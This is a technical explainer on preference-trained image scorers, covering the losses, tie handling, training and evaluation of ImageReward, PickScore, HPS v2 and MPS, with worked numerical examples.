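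Experiments do not clearly favour the full likelihood. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which longer rankings improve efficiency in theory, but splitting the same rankings into pairs is faster to compute and performs better in practice. It also cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that when some preferences are almost certain, small changes in them can greatly alter the predictions for other comparisons, and that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to this than Bradley–Terry.

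Plackett–Luce also makes the strong assumption that a person's ordering of A and B is independent of their ordering of C and D. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that a ranking of K items therefore contains K/2 independent comparisons, but cautions that this may be an artefact of the model. A person ranking several copies of the same two items would probably not judge each pair of copies independently. The basic formula also does not allow ties, whereas a developer who trains on pairs can leave the tied ones out.

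### Cross-attention and frozen layers

ImageReward's backbone is BLIP, which, like CLIP, was pretrained on images and captions but combines them differently. CLIP encodes the prompt and the image separately and compares them only in the final cosine, so a single vector has to hold everything about the image that might matter for any prompt. BLIP has a text encoder with cross-attention, which calculates how much weight each word should give each part of the image and mixes in information from those parts. For "a red cup on a blue table", the vector for "red" can draw on the patches that contain the cup.

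A small scoring head of a few ordinary network layers turns the combined features into one number. Unlike a cosine, this number has no upper or lower limit. In practice, ImageReward's scores are roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Training was difficult because the network quickly overfitted. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem with InstructGPT and solved it by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together. Xu and colleagues reduced it by freezing some of BLIP's layers, leaving their pretrained weights unchanged during training. With fewer weights to adjust, a network is less able to memorise individual images, but it cannot adapt to preferences if too many layers are frozen. Freezing 70% of the layers gave the best accuracy. The results also depended on the learning rate and batch size, which the team chose by testing many combinations on held-out data.

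### How well ImageReward predicted people

Xu and colleagues tested the scorers on 6,399 pairs from 466 prompts kept out of training. In a second test, people picked the best and worst of eight images for each of 371 other prompts. The table gives percentages.

| Scorer | Pairs predicted correctly | Best of eight ranked first | Worst of eight ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
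| CLIP similarity | 54.82 | 27.22 | 29.65 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.35 | 30.73 | 32.08 |
| BLIP similarity | 57.76 | 30.73 | 33.42 |
| HPS | 60.79 | 39.89 | 47.17 |
| ImageReward | 65.14 | 39.62 | 49.06 |

The first test favored ImageReward over HPS because the pairs came from the same annotation project as ImageReward's training data. The team also took the test prompts from annotators who agreed relatively often with the researchers. HPS was just as good at finding the single best image (the two scores, 39.89% and 39.62%, differ by one prompt out of 371). But ImageReward ranked the best image in its top four 90.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% for HPS. That gap could come from how the two were trained, since HPS had only seen which image won, but their backbones and data also differed.

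With BLIP as the backbone, accuracy rose by about two points as the training set grew from 1,000 prompts to 8,000. It was 63.07% with 1,000 prompts, 63.18% with 2,000, 64.71% with 4,000 and 65.14% with 8,000. Even if all the test pairs were independent, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the gain from 1,000 to 2,000 prompts could easily be chance.

Changing the backbone made as much difference as adding training prompts. A version built on CLIP reached 61.87% accuracy with 4,000 prompts and 62.98% with 8,000. BLIP did about as well with 1,000 prompts as CLIP with 8,000. Xu and colleagues suggest two causes, BLIP's cleaner pretraining captions and its joint encoding of text and image, but their experiment changed both at once.

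An accuracy of 65% is close to the rate at which annotators agree with each other. On 778 further pairs, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, and ImageReward agreed with an annotator equally often. The researchers agreed among themselves 71.2% of the time, though this varied widely from one researcher to another. A scorer can exceed the agreement rate between individuals by learning the majority view. ImageReward matched the majority choice of several annotators 70.5% of the time.

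The paper's introduction puts ImageReward's lead over CLIP at 38.6%, which is much more than the 10-point difference in accuracy. The figure matches a different test, in which each scorer selected its favourites from up to 64 images per prompt and people compared the selections. ImageReward's selections beat CLIP's 69.3% of the time and lost 30.7% of the time, a difference of 38.6 points. Small advantages on single pairs add up when a scorer chooses from many images. (Xu and colleagues also used the scores to tune a generator directly, with a method called ReFL.)

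The ImageReward team also checked whether average scores put whole generators in the right order. The researchers themselves ranked images from six generators on 100 user prompts, and ImageReward's average scores on user prompts gave the same order. CLIP similarity put Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, while the human judges put it fourth. FID's order had almost no relation to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Part of this gap came from the prompts, because the team calculated FID on captions from a standard photo dataset, and ImageReward's own correlation with the human order fell to 0.77 on those captions.

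## PickScore's KL objective, step by step

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced a scorer called PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic*, a month after ImageReward. They fitted it to more than 580,000 votes from users of a web app, who saw two images for a prompt and either picked one or called a tie. Like HPS, PickScore uses the CLIP architecture, but its training loss is a KL divergence. When a vote has a clear winner, this loss equals the pairwise loss from language-model alignment. The two losses differ only for ties and for pairs on which several people disagree.

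### From two images to a predicted vote

PickScore starts from CLIP-H, a larger, openly released version of CLIP. For a prompt x and an image y, the score is

s(x, y) = T · (text vector · image vector).

The dot inside the brackets is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The *PickScore* code scales both vectors to length 1 first, so the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. T is CLIP's learned temperature. (Some papers divide by a small number τ instead of multiplying by T, which comes to the same thing with τ = 1/T.)

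The cosines of competing images lie close together. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports average PickScores between 0.220 and 0.232 for the generator Stable Diffusion XL and several tuned versions of it. These values are on the cosine scale, before multiplication by T.

A softmax over the two scores gives the predicted vote. With d for the difference s₁ − s₂,

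p̂₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = logistic(d), and p̂₂ = 1 − p̂₁.

With T at 100, the cap for CLIP, cosines of 0.22 and 0.20 become scores of 22 and 20, so the difference is 2 and the prediction is 0.881.

The network scores each image separately, and only the softmax compares them. Su and colleagues point out that scoring them separately assumes a preference depends on each image's own qualities and not on how the two interact. But it also lets a developer score a single image without a second one for comparison.

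### The loss for a clear vote and for a tie

The target p records what the user did. It is (1, 0) if the user picked the first image, (0, 1) if the user picked the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The loss is

L = p₁(ln p₁ − ln p̂₁) + p₂(ln p₂ − ln p̂₂),

which is the KL divergence of the prediction from the vote. An entry of 0 in the target contributes nothing, because p ln p approaches 0 as p does. The order of the two distributions matters. If they were swapped, the formula would contain the logarithm of 0 for every clear vote, and the loss would be infinite.

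For a vote for the first image, the second term disappears and ln 1 is 0, so

L = −ln p̂₁ = −ln logistic(s₁ − s₂).

When the vote is for the second image, the two scores swap places in the loss. Stiennon and colleagues used this loss for summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues averaged it over the pairs in each ranking for InstructGPT. Kirstain and colleagues call their objective analogous to InstructGPT's, and for a single pair with a winner the two are identical.

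The KL form is therefore equivalent to the pairwise loss if every vote has a winner. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used the KL form on such data, and could have used the pairwise loss instead. Both forms remain in use. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained generators against PickScore and against a new scorer that it fitted with the plain Bradley–Terry objective.

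For a tie, the loss is

L = ½(ln ½ − ln p̂₁) + ½(ln ½ − ln p̂₂) = −ln 2 − ½ ln(p̂₁p̂₂).

The two predictions sum to 1, so their product is largest when both are ½. The product is then ¼, and the loss is −ln 2 + ½ ln 4, which is 0. Any difference between the scores makes the product smaller and the loss positive. When the difference is large, the loss grows by about half a unit for each extra unit of difference.

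### Why cross-entropy trains the same scorer

Christiano and colleagues used the same half-and-half target for tied video clips, but with a cross-entropy loss. KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target, which is 0 for a clear vote and ln 2, or about 0.693, for a tie. Since that entropy is constant for each pair, the two losses have the same gradient.

The gradient has a simple form. From the definition of the logistic function, ln p̂₁ is −ln(1 + exp(−d)), and ln p̂₂ is the same minus d. Since p₁ + p₂ = 1, the cross-entropy −p₁ ln p̂₁ − p₂ ln p̂₂ becomes

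ln(1 + exp(−d)) + p₂d.

Its derivative with respect to d is −exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d)) + p₂, and the fraction is p̂₂, so the derivative is p₂ − p̂₂. Because each pair of probabilities sums to 1, this equals

p̂₁ − p₁,

the prediction minus the target. Gradient descent moves d in the opposite direction, so the difference grows when the prediction for the first image is too low and shrinks when it is too high.

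The gradient always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of any single vote. But a careless vote against a clearly better image still has nearly the maximum effect. If the difference is 10 and the user clicks on the wrong image, the gradient is 0.99995, because PickScore's loss doesn't allow for random answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, and under their formula the same mistake would have a gradient of about 0.001.

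### The example with numbers

For the same two images, with cosines of 0.22 and 0.20 and T at 100, the scores differ by 2. The predicted chance of a vote for the first image is therefore 0.881.

| The user's vote | Target | KL loss | Cross-entropy | Gradient with respect to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | (1, 0) | 0.127 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| Second image | (0, 1) | 2.127 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
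| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.434 | 1.127 | 0.381 |

A vote for the first image, to which the scorer assigns a probability of 88%, increases the score difference slightly. A vote for the second image reduces it, with a gradient about seven times as large. The tie also reduces it, because 88% is too high if the user has no preference.

The gradient reaches the encoders through the formula for the score. After a vote for the second image, training turns that image's vector towards the prompt's vector and the first image's vector away from it. It also turns the prompt's vector towards the second image's vector and away from the first's. T multiplies all these changes, so it affects how strongly a vote changes the encoders as well as how confident the prediction is.

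If the developer also trains T, the gradient of the loss with respect to T is (p̂₁ − p₁) times the difference of the cosines. In the example, this is 0.881 × 0.02, or about 0.018, after a vote for the second image, and about −0.002 after a vote for the first. Training therefore lowers T after a confident mistake and raises it slightly after a correct prediction. Over many votes, T settles where the scorer's confidence matches how often it is right, unless T reaches the cap first.

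### When voters split

The same formula works for any division of votes. Suppose seven of ten voters choose the first image. The target is (0.7, 0.3), and the gradient p̂₁ − 0.7 is zero when the prediction is 0.7. The best score difference is therefore ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85, or a cosine difference of 0.0085 with T at 100. If the score difference is 2, as in the example, the gradient is 0.181, so training reduces the difference.

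Training on the ten votes separately gives the same result. Seven votes have a gradient of −0.119 and three have a gradient of 0.881, so their mean is again 0.181. This holds for any split, because the mean of "prediction minus vote" is the prediction minus the mean vote. A developer can therefore replace the ten votes with one soft label, but must give it ten times the weight of a single vote to keep the same influence on training. The match is exact only if all ten votes are in the same update, because otherwise the network changes between them.

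A majority label turns seven votes to three into (1, 0), so the gradient becomes p̂₁ − 1, which is negative at every finite difference. It is −0.30 when the difference is 0.85, −0.12 at 2 and −0.007 at 5, so training keeps increasing the difference, but more and more slowly. At a difference of 5, the scorer predicts that 99.3% of people will choose the first image, and the cross-entropy on the ten actual votes has risen from its minimum of 0.61 to 1.51.

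A pair with only one vote has the same problem, and web-app data consist mostly of such pairs. The network still learns moderate score differences because it uses the same weights for similar pairs, whose votes often conflict. If ten users each vote on a different pair of castle images and seven prefer the sharper image, the network can predict 0.7 for the sharper image in pairs like these. This works only if training stops before the network starts to memorise individual votes.

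Some developers collect several votes on each pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, took over PickScore's loss for a scorer called MPS and averaged the labels of three annotators. Two votes to one would give a target of (0.67, 0.33) and a best difference of ln 2, or 0.69. Their description of the loss lists only PickScore's three targets, though, so they may have rounded the averages before training. (Some scorers from 2025 and 2026 go further and attach an estimate of uncertainty to each score.)

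### Models that give ties their own probability

Users of the web app could choose either image or a tie, but PickScore's softmax predicts only two outcomes. After training, Kirstain and colleagues added a rule that predicts a tie when p̂₁ and p̂₂ differ by less than a threshold, which they chose on validation data. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the rule would predict a tie whenever both probabilities are between 40% and 60%, or equivalently when the scores differ by less than 0.41.

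Rao and Kupper's and Davidson's extensions of the Bradley–Terry model predict ties directly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out the reasoning behind them. Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge can't perceive very small differences and calls a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. The probabilities are

P(first wins) = logistic(d − α),
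P(second wins) = logistic(−d − α),

and a tie has the remaining probability. Davidson wanted to keep Luce's choice rule, so he gave the tie a worth of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the other two. With scores a and b, the worths are exp(a) for a win by the first, exp(b) for a win by the second and 2ν exp((a + b)/2) for a tie. Each outcome's probability is its share of the total. The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and at ν = 0 the Bradley–Terry model returns.

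Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good items tie half the time, which gives α = ln 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. The resulting probabilities are below, in the order first wins, tie, second wins.

| Score difference | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.711, 0.246, 0.043 | 0.534, 0.393, 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.948, 0.046, 0.006 | 0.776, 0.210, 0.014 |

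With ties excluded, Davidson's model gives the first item 88.1% of the wins at a difference of 2, the same as Bradley–Terry, while Rao–Kupper gives it 94.3%. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) attributes this gap to Rao and Kupper's threshold, which affects both whether there is a tie and who wins, whereas Davidson's model separates the two.

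PickScore's half-and-half target is closely related to Davidson's model. If ν = 1 and q = logistic(d/2), Davidson's probabilities for a first-image win, a tie and a second-image win are q², 2q(1 − q) and (1 − q)². A voter would produce the same probabilities by making the comparison twice, independently, picking the first image with probability q each time, and reporting a tie if the two results disagree. The negative logarithm of the probability of a first-image win is −2 ln q, which is twice PickScore's loss at a difference of d/2. For a tie, it is twice PickScore's tie loss at d/2, plus ln 2.

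Minimising PickScore's loss is therefore the same as fitting Davidson's model with all the score differences doubled and ν fixed at 1. The doubling doesn't change the order of the images or, after rescaling, the predicted votes. Fixing ν, however, assumes a particular tie rate for equally good pairs. If users actually call a tie on only a fifth of those pairs, Davidson's model can fit that rate by estimating ν from the data, but PickScore's loss can't.

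Even when ν is free, ties affect the scores in much the same way. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that Davidson's best fit matches each item's expected points to its observed points, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Ten ties therefore give each image five points, as does an even split of ten votes. The number of ties enters the fit only through ν. PickScore's loss doesn't account for this number, so it treats ten indifferent users the same as ten who split evenly.

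Ties pull scores together more strongly in Rao and Kupper's model. At a score difference of 2, the gradient for a tie is 0.67, compared with 0.38 for PickScore's loss and 0.23 for Davidson's model with ν = 1. Switching from one to another therefore changes how strongly ties affect the scores.

### Whether tie models work better

The experiments disagree, partly because researchers define ties differently. Chen and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation on translation and summarisation. When they added pairs of nearly equal quality and labelled the slightly better text as the winner, results got worse. When they marked the same pairs as ties and used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, the loss of quality disappeared. This is good evidence against forcing a winner on close pairs, but not against the half-and-half target, which doesn't force one.

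Developers of video scorers have favoured Rao–Kupper-style models, which account for ties. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) found that, on validation data, a plain Bradley–Terry scorer gave many tied pairs sizeable score differences. The tie model kept those differences near zero and still separated the clear winners.

That paper and *Reward Lightning* (2026) both set the tie parameter to 5, so under the model two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. Both papers compare the tie model with plain Bradley–Terry, but neither compares it with half-and-half targets, which also pull the scores of a tied pair together.

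*SoliReward* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its annotators labelled videos one at a time for problems such as deformed bodies, and the developers then built pairs from the labels. A tie model trained on all the pairs was less accurate than a model whose loss left out pairs of two bad videos, and a generator trained against the tie model produced less convincing people. Two videos can both be deformed without being equally bad, so these pairs were not real ties. This objection is much weaker for PickScore's data, where a tie means that a person looked at two images and reported no preference.

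Outside image and video scoring, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's model with simpler ways to handle ties, including giving each side half a win and dropping the ties. Davidson's model fitted significantly worse, which surprised the authors because Davidson designed it for ties. Together, the results give a developer good reason to keep genuine ties out of the winner-and-loser pairs, but no clear reason to replace the half-and-half target.

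### Weighting votes by prompt

The web app kept the chosen image on the screen and replaced the rejected one, so a user could cast many votes on one prompt. The training set has 583,747 votes on 37,523 prompts, an average of about 16 votes per prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the votes. A popular image can also appear in a long run of pairs, much as each answer in an InstructGPT ranking appears in several pairs.

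To reduce the risk of overfitting to a few prompts, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each vote in inverse proportion to the number of votes on its prompt. Suppose a castle prompt has 100 votes and a dog prompt has 4. Each castle vote gets a weight of 0.01 and each dog vote 0.25, so both prompts have a total weight of 1. Across the dataset, this reduces the heavily repeated prompts' share of the total weight from 34.9% to about 4.7%. The loss for a batch is the weighted average of its votes' losses, so a vote's influence also depends on which other votes are in the batch.

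Like PickScore's weighting, InstructGPT's loss gives every prompt equal weight, but InstructGPT uses all the pairs from a prompt in one update, while PickScore leaves them scattered over many batches. PickScore's network can therefore still train on the same image repeatedly, though each repetition has a smaller effect.

The weighting gives a hundred votes on different images for one castle prompt no more total influence than the only vote on a dog prompt, even though the hundred votes contain more information. Rare prompts gain the most influence, but the only evidence on such a prompt can be one careless click. Kirstain and colleagues report no run without the weights, so it is unclear how much the weighting helped.

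### The training run

Training took 4,000 steps with 128 votes per batch, or 512,000 votes in total. This is about 88% of the training set, so PickScore's run ended before a second pass, which Ouyang and colleagues had found quickly led to overfitting. Zhang and colleagues trained MPS with the same batch size for 30,000 steps, more than four passes over their roughly 900,000 pairs.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to a peak of 0.000003 over 500 warm-up steps and then fell linearly. Every 100 steps, the team measured accuracy on the validation set without letting the model predict ties, and they kept the most accurate version. The validation set has only 500 examples, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the choice between two versions with similar accuracy is partly luck.

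Training took less than an hour on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre chips. Kirstain and colleagues did not search for better settings and suggest that doing so might improve the results. The HPS v2 team kept the 4,000 steps and the batch size but used an automatic search for other settings. They also trained only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder.

### Other images in the batch as negatives

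Fine-tuning on votes might damage CLIP's general ability to match texts with images. Kirstain and colleagues therefore tried a second loss, closer to CLIP's original training, in which the softmax also includes the images from the rest of the batch. With 128 pairs in a batch, it covers 256 images, two made for the prompt and 254 made for others. The target probability is still 1 for the chosen image, or 0.5 for each of the two in a tie.

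This loss is the sum of two parts. If Σ is the total of exp(s) over all 256 images, then for a vote for the first image

−ln(exp(s₁) / Σ) = −ln(exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))) − ln((exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) / Σ).

The first part is PickScore's ordinary loss. The second is small when the prompt's two images score far above the other 254, and it doesn't depend on which of the two the user chose. Suppose the prompt's images have cosines of 0.22 and 0.20, as before, and all the others have 0.15. With T at 100, the first part is 0.127 and the second is 0.186, so the second contributes more to the loss. Training on the second part also raises the scores of both images, including the one the user rejected.

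The variant reached 65.2% accuracy on the test set, compared with 70.5% for PickScore. Kirstain and colleagues had expected only a minimal loss and don't explain the drop. Judging from the formula, accuracy may have dropped because the variant keeps the full preference loss but must also use the same weights to separate castles from dogs, which doesn't help it choose between two castles. The test measured only how well each version predicted votes, so it doesn't show whether the extra images preserved CLIP's matching ability, which was the reason for including them.

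### PickScore's recipe beside InstructGPT's

The largest remaining difference is the network. Ouyang and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and a new final layer for the score. PickScore needs no new layer, because CLIP's scaled cosine similarity is already a score.

| | PickScore | InstructGPT's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | KL divergence between the vote and a softmax over two scores | −ln logistic(score difference), averaged over the pairs in a ranking |
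| Ties | Kept, with a target of (0.5, 0.5) | Dropped |
| Repeated prompts | Weight inversely proportional to the number of votes on the prompt | All pairs from a prompt in one batch element |
| Architecture | Separate text and image encoders (CLIP-H), scaled cosine | Language model with a final layer that returns one number |

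## What the voters were asked and how well the scores predicted them, 2023 to 2024

PickScore's loss works with any collection of votes, so the scores depend on who voted and what question they answered. Three large datasets from 2023 and 2024 differ in both. For Pick-a-Pic, users of a web app chose between images for prompts they had written themselves. For HPD v2, paid annotators followed written rules to rank images for other people's prompts. For MHP, paid annotators judged each pair overall and on looks, fine detail and agreement with the prompt.

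### Pick-a-Pic: users voting on their own prompts

Kirstain and colleagues found their users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. The app kept the winner of each vote on the screen and put a new image beside it, until the user changed the prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, at several guidance scales. (The guidance scale controls how strongly a generator follows the prompt.)

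Keeping the winning image for the next vote makes later votes lopsided. By the tenth vote on a prompt, the surviving image has outlasted nine others. If the user's taste is consistent and the new images are no better on average than the old ones, the newcomer wins only one time in eleven. The data therefore repeats individual images as well as prompts. The team tried to offset the heavy repetition of prompts by weighting the votes.

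While piloting the app, the team tried asking users to choose among four images, between two, and between two with a tie option. Two images with a tie option did best on user engagement and agreement between raters. However, annotators differ in how often they call ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a paper on aesthetic judgements, some never called a tie while others did so on up to 25.7% of pairs, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group.

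Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team banned people who voted unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once. It also capped each user at 1,000 interactions and raised that limit from time to time. PickScore's training votes came from 4,375 users, who cast an average of about 133 each.

### Half points for ties

The test set has 500 votes, each from a different user on a different prompt, and none of these prompts appears in the training set. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's vote, half a point if only the vote or only the prediction is a tie, and zero if the user preferred the other image.

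Under this rule, a scorer can beat 50% without using the images. If 68 of the 500 votes are ties, a program that always predicts a tie earns 68 full points and 432 half points, or 56.8%. Kirstain and colleagues report this figure as their random baseline, and the LAION aesthetic predictor gets the same score. The baseline probably comes from always predicting a tie, because picking one of the two images at random would give 50%.

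PickScore reached 70.5%, compared with 66.7% for HPS, 61.1% for ImageReward and 60.8% for the original CLIP-H. Human experts reached 68.0%, so Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman.

The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they had only the prompt and the two images to guess which one a stranger had chosen. The user who wrote "Alexander the great, cover art, colorful", for example, may have voted with a particular book or face in mind. Kirstain and colleagues say that "superhuman" means better than an annotator who doesn't know the user's context, idea and motivation. The term doesn't mean that PickScore is better than the users at picking the image they want.

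PickScore also had advantages over the experts. It had trained on more than half a million votes from the same app, and the team tuned its threshold for calling ties on separate validation votes, while the experts used their own judgment. Some of its lead of 2.5 percentage points may also be luck, since it amounts to only 12.5 points out of 500.

### Ranking generators and choosing from a hundred images

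The team next checked whether PickScore could rank whole generators. They calculated Elo ratings from about 14,000 votes on the test prompts, covering 45 versions of four generators at different guidance scales. The Elo system comes from chess and uses the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. After each vote, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, with larger changes for more surprising results. The team repeated the calculation with each scorer's predictions in place of the users' votes. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, the team shuffled the order 50 times and averaged the results.

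PickScore's ratings had a correlation of 0.790 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.670 for HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP-H. The comparison favored PickScore because its training votes came from the same app and generators.

In a smaller comparison, experts ranked nine generator versions using images made from 100 photo captions. PickScore's correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.917, while that of FID, the older measure of closeness to real photographs, was −0.900. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that the guidance scale explains FID's negative correlation. Raising the scale makes images more vivid, which people usually like, but less similar to the photographs FID compares them with.

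For best-of-n selection, the team generated 100 images for each of 100 test prompts. They combined five random starting points with 20 templates, some of which added phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. Experts then compared PickScore's favourite with other choices:

| PickScore's favourite against | Experts preferred PickScore's |
|---|---|
| A random image from the plain prompt | 71.4% |
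| A random image from any template | 82.0% |
| CLIP-H's favourite | 71.3% |
| The aesthetic predictor's favourite | 85.1% |

The win rate is higher against a random template than against the plain prompt, so the added phrases seem to have made the average image worse. The aesthetic predictor did worst of all, perhaps because it ignores the prompt and could pick an attractive image that didn't match it from the 100 available. PickScore sometimes makes a similar mistake. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often picked better-looking images than CLIP-H did, but that these sometimes matched the prompt less well.

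### HPD v2: paid annotators and written rules

In June 2023, a month after PickScore, Wu and colleagues released the dataset HPD v2 and a scorer fitted to it, HPS v2. They argued that the anonymity of online voters makes it hard to control quality or study bias, so they instead hired 50 people to rank images and 7 to check the rankings. They paid them 20 to 25 yuan an hour. Candidates first ranked 300 groups of images, and the team hired 61% of them. Most were between 25 and 35, and none had special training in art.

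The prompts came from photo captions and from DiffusionDB, the collection of user-written prompts that ImageReward also used. About 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention ArtStation, a website for artists. Such words may have no effect on a generator whose training data lacked them. Some prompts are also contradictory, such as one for a hyperrealistic Renaissance oil painting. The team had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence.

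The training set has 107,515 groups of four images. One person ranked each group, which gives 645,090 pairs. The test set has 400 groups of nine generated images, and 100 of the groups also include a real photograph. Ten annotators ranked each group. Five of the nine generators in the test set are missing from the training set, so the test also covers unfamiliar kinds of image.

The annotators' guide puts image quality ahead of how well the image matches the prompt. If image A is more attractive and lifelike than image B, or B is badly distorted or blurred, then "even if Image (B) aligns better with the prompt, Image (A) should take precedence". For a prompt asking for a cat with two horns, the guide ranks a well-drawn cat with elf ears above a blurred and misshapen one. Annotators should choose the image that better matches the prompt only when the two are about equally attractive. The guide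 also warns that machine translation may garble names, so at least some annotators seem to have worked from translated prompts.

The annotators had instructions to favour looks over accuracy to the prompt, and the results reflect this. The aesthetic predictor, which never receives the prompt, got 76.8% on the HPD v2 test, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward and 65.1% for CLIP-H. A scorer fitted to these votes is therefore likely to favour looks too.

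HPS v2, a CLIP-H network with only its later layers trained on the KL objective, reached 83.3%. It reached 82.9% with the whole text encoder frozen and 78.4% with the whole image encoder frozen. Training the text encoder alone therefore closed most of the gap between CLIP-H's 65.1% and HPS v2's 83.3%, possibly because the text encoder can shift every prompt's vector towards features that attractive images share.

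Wu and colleagues chose their training settings by accuracy on the test set, which inflates their result. The effect is probably small, since most of the settings they list score within a point of the best.

Accuracy varied greatly depending on which two generators made the images in a pair. HPS v2 was right on 98.8% of pairs between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 72.0% of pairs between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and version 1.4. Between VQGAN+CLIP and VQ-Diffusion, neither of which was in the training data, it was right on 51.5%, hardly better than guessing. An average over many generators therefore depends heavily on how many easy pairs the test contains.

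### Human agreement as a ceiling

Because people disagree, no scorer can predict every individual vote, but the rate at which two people agree puts bounds on the best possible accuracy. If the same share q of people prefer the more popular image in every pair, two people agree at the rate a = q² + (1 − q)², and a scorer that always picks the popular image is right at the rate

q = ½ + ½√(2a − 1).

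If instead people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy equals a. Every other case falls between these two values. Two HPD v2 annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, so the best possible accuracy in predicting one annotator's votes is between 78.1% and 87.5%. Two ImageReward annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, which puts the best possible accuracy on that data between 65.3% and 77.7%.

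Wu and colleagues also compared individual annotators with the group's average ranking and found 85.0% agreement. A scorer that reproduced the average ranking perfectly would therefore predict individual votes 85.0% of the time.

The human figure that matches HPS v2's 83.3% is the 85.0% for one person against the average, and HPS v2 falls slightly short of it. The 78.1% for one person predicting another has a different target, so it can't be used to show that the scorer beats people. The accuracies the team lists for each pair of generators are all multiples of 1/400, or of 1/100 where one image is a real photograph, and their weighted average is 83.3%. The test has 400 groups, so each pair of images must have counted once, with a single pooled verdict, and not ten times with ten separate votes. In principle, a scorer could match the pooled verdict every time, so 85% is not a ceiling.

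Pick-a-Pic has no comparable ceiling because its test set has only one vote per pair. The experts' 68.0% measures how well strangers guess a user's choice, and a good scorer might do much better.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, give more recent figures for agreement. Three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of images from different versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. When neither of two annotators called a tie, they chose the same image 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third answer, agreement was 75.6%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.49, meaning that agreement was roughly halfway between the 52% or so expected by chance and 100%.

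That is more agreement than on ImageReward's or HPD v2's pairs, but the difference may come from the prompts rather than from people's tastes converging. A fifth of the prompts asked for coloured shapes in given numbers and positions, and annotators will agree more often about whether an image has three red circles than about which of two castles is prettier.

### MHP: four judgements on every pair

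A single vote does not record why someone preferred an image. Zhang and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, therefore asked annotators about four dimensions: aesthetics (composition, light and colour), detail quality (texture, blur and distorted faces or hands), semantic alignment (how well the image matches the prompt, including the number and position of objects), and an overall judgement.

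Their dataset, MHP, has 918,315 choices between pairs of images, covering 607,541 images and 66,389 prompts. The collected prompts were spread unevenly across seven categories, such as characters, animals and food, so the team had GPT-4 write more prompts for the rare categories. In about 80% of the pairs, the two images came from different generators, and in the rest they came from the same one. There were 170 annotators and 28 inspectors, and three annotators judged each pair.

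The annotators rated both images from 1 to 5 on each dimension, and the team converted each pair of ratings into a vote for the higher-rated image, or a tie if the ratings were equal. This discards how far apart the two ratings were, but it also removes differences between strict and generous raters, which can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale.

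### One network with four scores

Zhang and colleagues' scorer, MPS, takes a prompt, an image and a dimension, which is described by a short list of words. The words for aesthetics are light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance and artistry, and those for alignment are quantity, attributes, position, number and location.

CLIP first produces a vector for each word of the prompt and each patch of the image. A cross-attention layer then combines them by weighting the words for each patch, whereas ImageReward weights the patches for each word.

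The condition mask limits which words the patches can use. The network compares every word of the prompt with the list for the chosen dimension. If a word's similarity falls below a threshold, the mask adds negative infinity to its attention value before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. For example, three words with attention values of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the mask removes the middle word, the weights become 0.88, 0 and 0.12. For the prompt "two red boats on a misty lake", the alignment mask might keep "two", "red" and "on", while the aesthetics mask might keep "misty".

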